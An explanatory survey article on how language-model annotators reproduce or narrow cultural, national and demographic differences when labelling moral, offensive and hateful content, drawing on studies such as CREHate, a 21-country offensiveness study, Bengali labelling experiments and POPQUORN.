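# Cultural and minority skew when language models label moral content

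## How moral content is labelled and what skew means

Content labelling, or annotation, means reading a text and assigning it a category, such as "hateful", "wrong" or "appeals to loyalty". The person or program that assigns the category is the annotator. Social scientists use the labels to study how people argue, and engineers use them to train and test software, such as the filters that remove abuse from social media. For most of the field's history, annotators were people, usually students or crowd workers paid by the item. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it, now do much of this work. A language model that replaces a human annotator is called a model annotator.

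Replacing human annotators with a language model matters much more when the label is "morally wrong" than when it is "contains a phone number", because people disagree about what is wrong, partly along lines of country, social group and moral outlook. This raises the questions of whose reading the model's label reproduces and how much of the disagreement it preserves.

### How several readings become one label

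To make a labelled dataset, researchers usually write guidelines that define the categories, recruit and perhaps train annotators, and give each text to several of them. They then combine the answers into one label, since standard training methods require a single right answer per text. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes the usual ways of doing this: a majority vote, an average, or a ruling by an "expert", who is often one of the researchers. A majority label is the single label that researchers keep for a text because most of its annotators chose it.

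The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus is a good specimen. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, collected 16,123 comments from the discussion site Reddit and had people mark which moral concerns each one expressed. Their categories come from moral foundations theory, a psychological scheme that sorts moral concerns into kinds. The original version had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A later revision split fairness in two, which gives six:

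- care: avoiding physical and emotional harm to others
- equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes
- proportionality: reward according to merit or effort
- loyalty: cooperation within one's own group, and competition with outsiders
- authority: deference to legitimate leaders and to tradition
- purity: avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination

Trager's team started with 27 undergraduates, trained them for two months, and then kept five to do most of the labelling. At least three people read each comment. A foundation counted as present if at least half of them had marked it.

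Several of those decisions could have been different. The team chose the final five annotators partly for how reliably they agreed with others, which removed some disagreement before the votes were counted. Trager and colleagues knew this, and told annotators not to put agreement ahead of their own beliefs. The annotators leaned liberal and came from richer families than the average American. The "at least half" rule also meant that two votes out of four were enough, which has a larger effect than one would guess.

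Majority voting also reflects some annotators' judgments better than others'. Prabhakaran and colleagues took three existing datasets and compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels on the same texts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the label "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. That difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, and there was no significant difference by gender or politics. Most datasets include only the final label, so later users can't run this check.

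### Why there is no answer key

Annotators who disagree about whether something is wrong or hateful have no physical fact to check, as they would if they disagreed about whether a photograph shows a cat. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) assume that a moral dilemma rarely has one correct answer, so they compare a model's judgments with the whole spread of human judgments.

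Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, used the term "human label variation" to name disagreement that reflects real differences in reading or values rather than carelessness. Clicking the wrong button or misreading the instructions is an error that better training can fix. But an annotator can consider disrespect towards a parent a moral matter, while a colleague considers it merely rude, without having made an error.

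Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two model answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) found that annotators differed in consistent ways when labelling moral content. The study used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for the five original moral foundations, with three to eight annotators per tweet. Adding a component that learns each annotator's habits to a standard text classifier raised its score at predicting individual labels from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100 (F1, a measure of accuracy suited to rare categories). Random slips cannot explain this gain, because they would not make labels easier to predict from knowing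 who gave them. The consistent differences need not be moral, however, since someone who misunderstands the guidelines in the same way every time is also predictable. Annotators agreed least about authority, loyalty and purity.

The same people can agree less on moral questions than on other questions. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of public "canceling", the annotators' agreement score was 0.501 when they labelled a text's stance and 0.222 when they judged its moral acceptability.

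Detailed rules can make annotators agree by giving them a shared standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave all of them the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. Another group applied detailed written criteria for hate speech and reached 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the criteria group, but with only a short definition, and reached 0.15. A company that wants its content policy applied consistently is right to want detailed rules. But the resulting labels reflect what the rule-writers decided, and high agreement among annotators is no evidence that the decision was correct.

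### What changes when a model does the labelling

In a panel of different people, a careless or eccentric annotator affects only the texts that person reads. A model annotator reads every text, so any leaning it has affects every label, and collecting more labels from the same model will not average the leaning away.

It also has no natural spread of opinion. Researchers who want one have to manufacture it. Russo and colleagues put each dilemma to a model as many times as they had human judgments of it, at a setting that lets the answer vary from run to run. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, used three models and three wordings of the instructions, which made nine labels per text. Neither procedure is much like asking nine people. Brown's team point out that a model is in effect one more annotator, and one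 that may already be an aggregate, since its training has compressed the writing of a great many people. (Perspective-taking, in which a model estimates how a named group would label an item, is a different request from asking for its own label.)

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes a shift from people writing labels to people checking a machine's labels. Checkers tend to anchor on the machine's label because confirming a plausible suggestion takes less effort than disputing it. Model labels that humans have "verified" may therefore contain less independent human judgment than the word implies.

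### Skew and narrowing in one example

Skew means that a model's labels are closer to one group's labels than to another's. Narrowing is a separate problem, in which the model's labels, or the reasons given for them, vary less than those of the people it stands in for.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose 20% of the available annotators belong to a minority, and for each of many acts, 80% of the minority and 30% of everyone else call the act wrong. Then 40% of all annotators call each act wrong (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40).

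If five annotators are drawn at random for each act and the majority label is kept, about 32% of the acts are labelled "wrong", since that label needs at least three of the five votes. A third of these five-person panels contain no minority member. Under this rule, larger panels preserve the minority's reading even less often, with the share of acts labelled "wrong" falling to about 15% with 25 annotators and about 2% with 101. A model that always gives the more common answer labels none of the acts "wrong", somewhat like a panel of unlimited size.

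The voting rule matters as much as who is on the panel. With four annotators and the "at least half" rule from the Reddit corpus, 52% of the acts are labelled morally wrong. Requiring three of the four votes lowers the figure to 18%, even though the annotators and their opinions are the same.

Two measures keep track of all this. The share gap, which Russo and colleagues use, is the absolute difference between the proportion of people who give a label and the proportion of model answers that give it:

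share gap = | human share − model share |

For the model that never says "wrong", the gap is |0.40 − 0| = 0.40.

Label entropy measures how evenly labels are spread. In the version that Brown and colleagues use, p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label x, and n is the number of possible labels:

label entropy = − Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

For two labels, normalized entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the labels split evenly. A 40/60 split gives −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.6 log 0.6) / log 2, or about 0.97. A model that always answers "not wrong" has an entropy of 0.

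| Source of the labels | Share "wrong" | Label entropy | Gap to all annotators | Gap to the minority | Gap to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 40% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Majority labels, panels of five | 32% | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Model that always gives the commoner answer | 0% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Model that answers "wrong" 60% of the time | 60% | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

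(The entropies here describe the spread of labels across many such acts. On any single act, a majority label has no spread at all.)

The last row shows skew without narrowing. That model's answers are exactly as varied as the annotators', but they are closer to the minority's view than to everyone else's. Narrowing without skew can occur with a different act, one that 40% of the minority and 40% of the rest call wrong. A model that always answers "not wrong" is then equally far from both groups, at 0.40, but its answers have no variety. Mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on its most likely answer, is one way this can happen.

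In the first row, the labels reproduce the whole population perfectly, yet they are closer to the larger group (0.10 away) than to the smaller one (0.40 away), because the larger group supplies most of the labels. A model's being closer to the majority group therefore does not by itself show that the model is skewed. The useful comparison is between the model's distance from the majority group and the distance expected from labels that match the population exactly.

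Accuracy, the most common way to score a model annotator, can completely hide narrowing. If accuracy is measured as how often a model matches a randomly chosen annotator, a model that always says "not wrong" scores 60% on the original act. A model that reproduces the human split by saying "wrong" at random 40% of the time scores only 52% (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). The model with no variety scores higher, even though it agrees with only 20% of the minority, compared with 70% of the larger group.

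Small panels also make the human side of the comparison less precise. When a population splits 40/60 on an act, three annotators drawn at random will all agree 28% of the time, and their label entropy will then be zero. Few datasets have close to the number of annotators per text, dozens if not hundreds, that Röttger and colleagues think a representative picture of beliefs requires.

### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

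The example assumes that groups label differently. The best large test of that assumption used only human raters, not language models. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions. Each person rated 40 social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive to extremely offensive, then filled in a questionnaire on the six moral foundations. The pool held 4,554 comments, half of them chosen because earlier annotators tended to disagree about them. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

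Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in the group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The exceptions were North America with Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa with the Indian cultural sphere, and Oceania with the East Asian group.

The regional effect held when Davani and colleagues controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status, and for how they had chosen the comments. Regional differences were somewhat smaller, but still clear, among the half of participants who had received a definition of extremely offensive language. This fits the finding by Röttger's team that a short definition does little to increase agreement.

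The regional differences are clear but not large. The widest gap between regions, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 of a standard deviation of the ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%, so knowing where an annotator lives helps only a little in predicting their ratings.

Davani's team ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether region is associated with a moral score that is in turn associated with the ratings. Two of the six moral foundations, care and purity, each explained a small part of the remaining regional effect. The association was clearer within countries, where a person who scored one point above the national average on care (scores run from 1 to 5) rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. A country's average score on either foundation had no significant effect on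 the ratings.

Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings follow individual values more than national norms. The variance figures support this, but the country averages are weaker evidence than they seem because there are only 21 of them. The estimate for national care scores was larger than the one for individual care scores (0.27), but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after rating the comments, so the study cannot establish that the values came first. *That is Unacceptable* supports the conclusion with different evidence, finding no significant relation between annotators' moral profiles and their age, gender or role. Recruiting by demographic quota may be a poor way to get a range of moral outlooks.

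Everyone in the 21-country study read English comments and reported strong English, so the participants from countries such as Egypt and Brazil were not a cross-section of the population. The researchers accept this and say they wanted to imitate ordinary commercial labelling, where workers around the world label English text. The Chinese participants gave unusually low ratings, possibly because of who signed up, but the regional differences remained when they were excluded.

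Davani's team then compared each region's majority votes with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that detects toxic comments. The scores matched the votes from Latin America and the Arab countries most closely, and those from Oceania and East Asia least. They also matched the votes of people who scored high on care more closely. Perspective is trained to detect toxicity, which is not quite the same as offensiveness, so modest correlations are unsurprising. The regional ordering is more surprising, because Davani's team assume that mostly North American websites use the English version. They suggest the closest match may be elsewhere because so many of the crowd workers who label such data live in the Global South.

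## Hate-speech labels in five English-speaking countries and in Bengali

To find out which country's judgments of hate speech a language model reproduces, researchers need posts labeled separately by people in each country. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built such a dataset, CREHate, in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. Its human labels remain more useful than its model scores, which are mainly of historical interest because the models tested are now several generations old.

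### One label per country

CREHate contains 1,580 English posts, 980 of which come from an older collection whose sources are mostly American. To balance them, Lee's team asked residents of Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups people in their country insult, and with what words. The team then searched local Reddit forums and the YouTube channels of news broadcasters for those words and kept 150 comments from each country.

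Five people from each of these four countries and five from the United States labelled every post "hate" or "non-hate". They used a written definition of hate speech as speech that targets people for an inherent characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Each country's label for a post was the majority vote of its five annotators. The instructions also asked annotators to consider how people of their nationality would see the post, so the labels are partly guesses about other people's views.

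All five countries gave the same label to 888 posts (56.2%). *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), which reused the dataset, counts 365 posts that every country labelled as hate, so most of the 888 were posts that no country considered hateful. One country disagreed with the other four on another 25.5% of the posts, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18% or so. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7% of posts), and Singapore and South Africa agreed least often (74.0%).

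### Two disputed posts

One comment from a British source reads: "Out of all the immigrants how many are gonna go back home?" Majorities in Australia and Britain called it hate, but majorities in Singapore, South Africa and the United States did not. The comment contains no slur and no local reference that a foreigner would miss. Whether people call it hate depends on whether they read it as a demand that immigrants leave or as a question about numbers. The definition doesn't resolve this, because readers disagree about whether the comment attacks anyone at all.

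If a model labels this comment "non-hate", it matches the labels of three countries but not those of the other two. A model's accuracy for a country is the share of posts on which it matches that country's label, so any gap in accuracy between two countries comes only from posts they labelled differently.

A joke about trees in Harlem is meant to compare Black people to apes. It was labelled hate in four countries but not in South Africa, even though 77% of the South African annotators were Black. Several of the five South Africans who read it probably didn't know that Harlem is a historically Black district of New York, which seems a likelier explanation than tolerance of the joke. Lee and colleagues list the joke among the posts that require local knowledge.

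A model annotator that always follows one country's reading of the immigration comment overrides a real difference of opinion. The Harlem joke is different because some people labeled it without knowing what Harlem is, and there is no good reason for a model that can correctly identify Harlem to copy their label. But both posts count in the same way towards a country's accuracy score.

Lee's team read 400 of the 692 disputed posts to look for the causes of disagreement. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong opinions on a divisive topic. These explanations are two researchers' guesses, since nobody asked the annotators why they voted as they did.

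### Comparing countries with random groups

Panels of five are so small that two from the same town would often give different labels. To measure how often, Lee's team pooled the 25 votes on each post, drew two groups of five votes at random, and recorded how often their majority labels matched across the whole dataset. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

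Australian and British labels agreed more than the average, by 3.2 standard deviations, while Singaporean and South African labels agreed less, by 8.4. Chance would almost never produce a result that far from the average, so the differences between countries are not just random variation between individuals.

Most of the disagreement between countries is individual noise, though, since random groups disagreed on 19% of posts and the average pair of countries disagreed on 21.2%. The effect of country looks enormous in standard deviations because they measure how certain the effect is, not how big. Davani and colleagues also found a small effect of country in their 21-country study.

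It's also unclear how much of the effect is nationality. Lee's team had to recruit on different crowd-work sites: Amazon Mechanical Turk for Americans, Tictag for Singaporeans and Prolific for everyone else. About 60% of the Singaporeans and 73% of the South Africans were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. (Labels also differed by annotators' race, gender and education.)

Lee and colleagues support the cultural explanation with an index of cultural distance, which correlates at −0.66 with how often two countries agree. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four pairs that include Singapore have by far the largest distances, so the correlation mostly reflects how Singapore differs from the other four countries. Among those four pairs, Singapore and South Africa are the closest on the index but agree the least.

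Singaporeans may not agree much among themselves about what counts as hate speech. Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, compared individual annotators in CREHate and found that two Singaporeans agreed with each other less often than a Singaporean agreed with an American.

### GPT-4 and the gap between the United States and Singapore

In their main test, Lee's team gave the posts and the definition to the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They used five wordings of the question and both orders of the two answers, and averaged the results. They ran the same test on four weaker models, including GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of posts on which each model matched each country's label.

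| Country whose labels count as correct | GPT-4, all posts | GPT-4, posts on which that country's annotators were unanimous | GPT-4, asked to label for that country | GPT-3.5, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.64 | 95.25 | 80.26 | 70.62 |
| Britain | 79.66 | 94.29 | 79.66 | 72.47 |
| South Africa | 78.03 | 92.82 | 77.44 | 69.28 |
| Australia | 78.02 | 93.54 | 77.95 | 72.39 |
| Singapore | 74.65 | 87.11 | 73.27 | 71.94 |

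GPT-4 matched American labels most often and Singaporean labels least often. Lee and colleagues report a gap of 6.79 points between the two, but that figure covers only the 980 mostly American posts. The gap is 5.99 points over all 1,580 posts and 4.67 points on the 600 newly collected comments.

If five Britons had labelled the posts for everyone, the gap would have been nearly the same as GPT-4's six points. Lee's figures imply that British labels matched American labels on about 82% of posts and Singaporean labels on about 77%. GPT-4's overall accuracy of about 78% was also not far below the 81% rate at which random groups of people agree with each other.

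A gap this size still shows skew. To produce it, GPT-4 must have matched the American label on more than 60% of the posts where the American and Singaporean labels differed.

The other models did not all show the same skew. GPT-3.5 matched Singapore's labels slightly better than American ones. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, matched American labels least well, although its scores for the five countries were within about a point of each other. Lee and colleagues conclude that current models favour the "core Anglosphere", meaning Australia, Britain and the United States, but the evidence comes mainly from GPT-4.

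Noisier labels do not seem to explain GPT-4's lower accuracy for Singapore. If a country's annotators often split three to two, their majority label is close to random, and no model can match it reliably. Lee's team therefore looked only at posts on which all five annotators from a country had agreed. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 95.25% for the United States and 87.11% for Singapore, widening the gap to about eight points. South Africa's annotators disagreed nearly as often as Singapore's, yet GPT-4 reached 92.82% on their unanimous posts.

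This makes noise unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it doesn't show that skew explains the rest. The unanimous posts are a different set for each country, and Singapore's may be harder to classify. Another of Lee's experiments, which trained seven small classifiers on one country's labels at a time, shows some sign of this. Four of the seven were least accurate for Singapore, even though they had been trained on Singapore's own labels.

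Lee's team tried to get GPT-4 to label for a specific country by adding the country's name to the question or telling the model to answer as someone from there (persona prompting). This changed between 6.5% and 8% of the answers, but it did not improve accuracy for any of the five countries. For Singapore, accuracy fell from 74.65% to 73.27%, and the labels GPT-4 gave for Singapore matched Britain's labels best, at 79.70%. GPT-4 either lacked information about what people in each country consider hateful or did not use it.

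### Have newer models closed the gap?

There appears to be no published country-by-country retest of a leading general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026. Cai and Zafarani ran GPT-5 on CREHate and report 71.08% accuracy, but they scored it against individual annotators instead of national majorities and did not break the result down by country. The figure therefore can't be compared with GPT-4's 78%. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* used only posts that all five countries labelled as hate, so it cannot show whether a model favours one country's labels.

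The nearest thing to a retest is a January 2026 entry on Wizwand's leaderboard *Cross-cultural hate speech detection on CREHate*, which lists a system called CALM at 85.29% for American labels and 81.38% for Singaporean ones. That would be a gap of about four points, smaller than GPT-4's, with the same two countries highest and lowest. The entry is weak evidence either way, because it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better underlying model and how much from training on data like CREHate.

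*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) tested eight open models on comments from Singapore in English, Chinese and Malay. The best model, Phi-4, reached an accuracy of 0.95 against labels that people had checked and settled. This is much better than GPT-4's result, but the test was easier because settling the labels removes the disputes that CREHate preserves. The models also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.42 at best. The study concludes that model annotators can't establish what share of comments is hateful, and reports only relative patterns, such as which groups attract more hate.

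The language of the prompt seems to matter more than whether it names a country. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tested how models that read both images and text judge hateful memes in several languages. Even large models leaned towards Western norms, but they leaned less when given instructions in the meme's language or a single worked example. Translating memes before judging them failed consistently, because the translation lost the cultural context.

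### Bengali comments and the fallback label

Bengali is a harder test than Singaporean English because models have seen far less of it in training. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bengali comments. The newest models were from the generation of OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0. None met the researchers' standard for a human-like annotator, and larger models were not reliably better than small ones.

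The scores in this study probably overstate how often models miss hate. The models chose among six labels, five of which were heavily overlapping kinds of hateful speech. For example, one comment demands that a cricket official be beaten with shoes and thrown out of his job. The correct label is "violence", so a model that answers "offensive" is marked wrong even though it detected the hostility. Accuracy rose when Hasan and colleagues shortened the list of labels, and removing "offensive" helped most.

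Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, used a simpler hate-speech label, hateful or not, which gives a better idea of whether models label too much or too little as hateful. They collected more than 58,000 Bengali comments from six platforms and divided them among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which labelled each comment's topic and sentiment, whether it was hateful, and whether it was sarcastic. Overall, the models chose the topic "Other" for 51.8% of comments, the sentiment "Neutral" for 65.3%, and "not hateful" for 95.4%.

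These numbers alone don't show an error, because most internet comments are not hateful and many are about nothing in particular. Checking the labels requires comparing them with people's labels for the same comments, which Pramanik's team collected for 500 of them. The table shows how many of the 500 received each fallback label.

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
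| Topic "Other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Sentiment "Neutral" | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Not hateful | 454 | 474 | 491 | 489 | 490 |
| Not sarcastic | 465 | 467 | 488 | 498 | 493 |

People labeled 90.8% of the comments "not hateful", and the models labeled 97.2% that way on average. People found 46 hateful comments, while the average model found 14. Even if all 14 were among the 46, the average model missed about 70% of the comments that people considered hateful. Pramanik and colleagues report that the models missed 79.9%, which is possible if people had labeled some of the comments that the models flagged "not hateful".

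This is narrowing, because label entropy on the hateful/not hateful question is 0.44 for the people and 0.18 on average for the models. It isn't evidence of cultural skew, because the study has only one group of human annotators and no comparison with English. The same models might be just as reluctant to call English comments hateful under the same instructions.

The instructions are a large part of the problem. Human annotators and models were both told to choose "Other", "Neutral" and "No" whenever a comment was unclear, but the models' prompt also told them to prioritize neutral labels where appropriate. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to the instructions and call it "instruction-induced label collapse". But they never ran the models without the fallback rule, so they can't separate its effect from a general tendency in the models to avoid hate labels.

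The instructions alone don't explain Claude's results either. Claude received the same instructions as the other models but used "Other" and "Neutral" much less often than people did. It labelled 231 comments negative, while the human annotators labelled 90 negative. Its sarcasm count nearly matched the human count. Like the other models, it flagged far fewer comments as hate than people did, but it flagged 26 while the others flagged between 9 and 11.

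Without human labels, a team might well have missed all this, because the models agreed with each other so often. Much agreement can arise by chance, since two models that each answer "no" at random 97% of the time will agree on about 94% of comments (0.97² + 0.03²). When Pramanik's team corrected for chance, the four models' agreement on sarcasm was no better than random, with a kappa of about −0.001. The four models never all labeled the same comment sarcastic.

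Software trained on the fallback labels also reproduces them. Pramanik's team trained classifiers on the models' labels and tested them on the 500 human-labelled comments. The classifiers for hateful content scored 0.48 or 0.49 on macro-F1, an average of the scores for the two labels. A program that labelled every comment "not hateful" would score about 0.48.

### Cultural errors that local readers catch

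A one-word label gives little idea of what a model failed to notice. *JuICE* (2026) gives more detail by testing whether models can mark the specific passages that a local reader would find culturally wrong, though it doesn't concern hate speech. The texts are stories, ideas and practical advice that language models wrote for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two local annotators and two models marked each of 1,050 texts, and an error stayed in the dataset only if all the human checkers accepted it.

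The study distinguishes "thin" errors, which one can look up or correct by rule, from "thick" errors, which depend on what things mean to local people. Naming a degree course that an Indonesian university doesn't offer is a thin error. It is a thick error to send the hero of a story set in Bangladesh to a coffee shop, when any local would expect a roadside tea stall. Another is using the smell of jasmine to suggest peace in an Indonesian story, since many Indonesians associate it with funerals and spirits.

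The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 0.50. The six best models each found between 38% and 69% of the factual errors, but only 19% to 31% of the cases of missing context, such as a list of Indonesia's religions that leaves out two of the officially recognized ones. No model found more than 48% of the errors that local annotators had spotted themselves.

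The human annotators also missed many errors. They marked 2.26 per text on average, while the finished dataset has about seven, so models were the first to flag many of the errors that people later confirmed. Thick errors made up a larger share of the errors found by people (46.5%) than of those found by Gemini (39.1%) or GPT (24.0%). The annotators came largely from universities, and older or less educated readers might have objected to other things.

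Thick errors made up a larger share of the errors people found in the American texts, at 69.7%, than in those from any other country, perhaps because the American texts had fewer language mistakes to distract the reader. The problem is therefore not simply that Western models misunderstand other countries. *JuICE* warns against ranking countries by these scores, because the texts differ in the number and subtlety of their errors.

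The Harlem joke and the Australian, British and Singaporean slurs in CREHate depend on the same sort of knowledge as the tea stall and the jasmine, so the weakness probably affects hate-speech labels too. But nobody has tested that directly with the models in *JuICE*. Explaining the categories of error to a model, with examples, helped a little. Google's open model Gemma 4 found 6.8 percentage points more of the thick errors this way, but also raised more false alarms. Giving it only examples of thin errors made it worse at finding four of the five kinds of thick error.

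## Race, gender and education: whether model labels favour majority groups

Within a country, a model's labels could also agree more with annotators of one race, gender or education level than another, for example with White or college-educated annotators. In the first studies of this question, the answer depended largely on the dataset.

### Two datasets with conflicting answers

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected labels from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn how their answers compare with other people's. The volunteers judged how acceptable 300 everyday actions were and whether 300 social media posts were hate speech. The study averaged each group's labels for each text and correlated the averages with GPT-4's labels. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly,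 and 0 means they are unrelated.

For everyday actions, GPT-4's labels correlated at 0.70 with those of White volunteers, 0.63 with Asian, 0.57 with Black and 0.54 with Latino volunteers. They also correlated better with college-educated volunteers (0.69) than with those who had stopped before high school (0.59), and better with men and women than with non-binary people. For hate speech, the correlation was highest with Asian volunteers (0.39), followed by White (0.38), Black (0.37) and Latino (0.31) volunteers. Later papers cite the hate speech result as evidence that GPT-4 matches Asian Americans best, but a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence for that claim.

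The other widely used dataset is POPQUORN, which Pei and Jurgens (2023) describe in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* They recruited a sample of Americans that matched the national population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, and in another, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did. These ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between levels of education.

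*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' ratings with the average POPQUORN rating from each group. On both tasks, the models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. On politeness, most models were also closer to women than to men. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) used the same dataset but drew only three ratings per text. It also found that models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, but did not find that they matched women better than men.

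### Four tasks and no consistent favourite

Brown and colleagues pooled four labelling tasks to see whether any pattern held more widely: toxicity in the NLPositionality posts, offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN, and toxicity in comments by Wikipedia editors. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash) labelled the texts under three wordings of the instructions, producing 75,223 labels.

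Brown's team then compared each model label with each individual annotator's label for the same text, scoring an exact match as 1 and anything else as 0. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a match while the others stay fixed:

log odds of a match = a + b₁ × label entropy + b₂ × prompt + b₃ × gender + b₄ × race + b₅ × education

The comparison was run separately for each model and dataset. Race, gender and education each had two values, such as White and non-White for race. The table shows which group's labels the models matched more often.

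| Task | Race | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, NLPositionality | Non-White | Women and non-binary people | No college |
| Offensiveness, POPQUORN | White | No clear difference for two of the three models | No college |
| Politeness, POPQUORN | White | Women and non-binary people | College |
| Toxicity, Wikipedia | Not recorded | Men | No clear difference |

Some of the politeness differences were not statistically significant. Within each dataset, the three models generally leaned the same way. Brown and colleagues infer that the leaning comes from the task or the annotator pool, not the models. But the same pattern would appear if the models shared a leaning that only shows on certain kinds of text.

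The preferences were also small. Brown's team report that the probability of agreeing with any group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. These numbers appear to be regression results converted to a scale on which 0.5 means no preference between two groups, rather than rates of agreement. If so, 0.55 means the odds of a match are 1.22 times as high for the favoured group (0.55 / 0.45). A model that matched 60% of the other group's labels would then match about 65% of the favoured group's.

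Label entropy, which measures how much annotators disagree about a text, predicted whether a model's label matched an annotator's far better than any demographic trait did. This is largely because a model can match only half the annotators when they split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", whichever label it chooses. The result therefore provides little evidence about which annotators the model matches when they disagree.

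Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern" for researchers who label data with models. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they say that mixed results from four datasets cannot provide clear evidence about bias. For a social scientist estimating what share of posts is toxic, a skew of up to five points may well matter less than the choice of model.

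### What the category "non-White" can hide

Grouping all non-White annotators together can hide a gap that affects only some of them. In POPQUORN, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian annotators did, and Hispanic annotators rated them 0.41 points less offensive than Asian annotators did, so a combined average describes few of these annotators.

Combining all non-White annotators into one group also shrinks any gap that affects only some of them. Black annotators make up about a fifth of the non-White annotators in NLPositionality. If a model matched Black annotators ten percentage points less often than White annotators, and matched the other non-White annotators as often as White annotators, the combined comparison would show a gap of only two points.

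NLPositionality is the dataset in which the models seemed to favour non-White annotators, and there are two further reasons to distrust that result. First, Brown's team count 296 White and 766 non-White annotators, but in the figures Santy and colleagues published, White people supplied 59% of the hate-speech labels from volunteers who gave an ethnicity. Counting people who gave no ethnicity as "non-White" could explain the difference, in which case the result is weak evidence about race. Second, the volunteers judged whether posts were hate speech, while the models judged whether they were toxic, which is a broader category.

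Without this dataset, the only evidence on race comes from the two POPQUORN tasks, and in both the models' labels were closer to those of White annotators. The evidence that the favoured group changes with the dataset is stronger for gender.

### Five datasets and one consistent gap

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, kept the ethnic groups separate. They had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash answer the same questions as human annotators about texts from five English datasets of offensive or hateful language, with 219,359 human annotations in all. In three of the datasets, the models matched the consensus better than the average individual annotator, so any gap between groups is not just a sign of poor labelling overall.

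Most gaps between groups changed from one dataset to another. The models' labels correlated better with women's labels in four datasets and with men's in the fifth, though some of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. They correlated better with Hispanic than with White annotators' labels in one dataset, but not in the other two that had enough Hispanic annotators to compare.

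The exception was that both models correlated less well with Black than with White annotators in all five datasets when Alipour's team averaged the ratings within each group. When the team used each group's majority label instead, Gemini's gap was no longer clear in two of the datasets.

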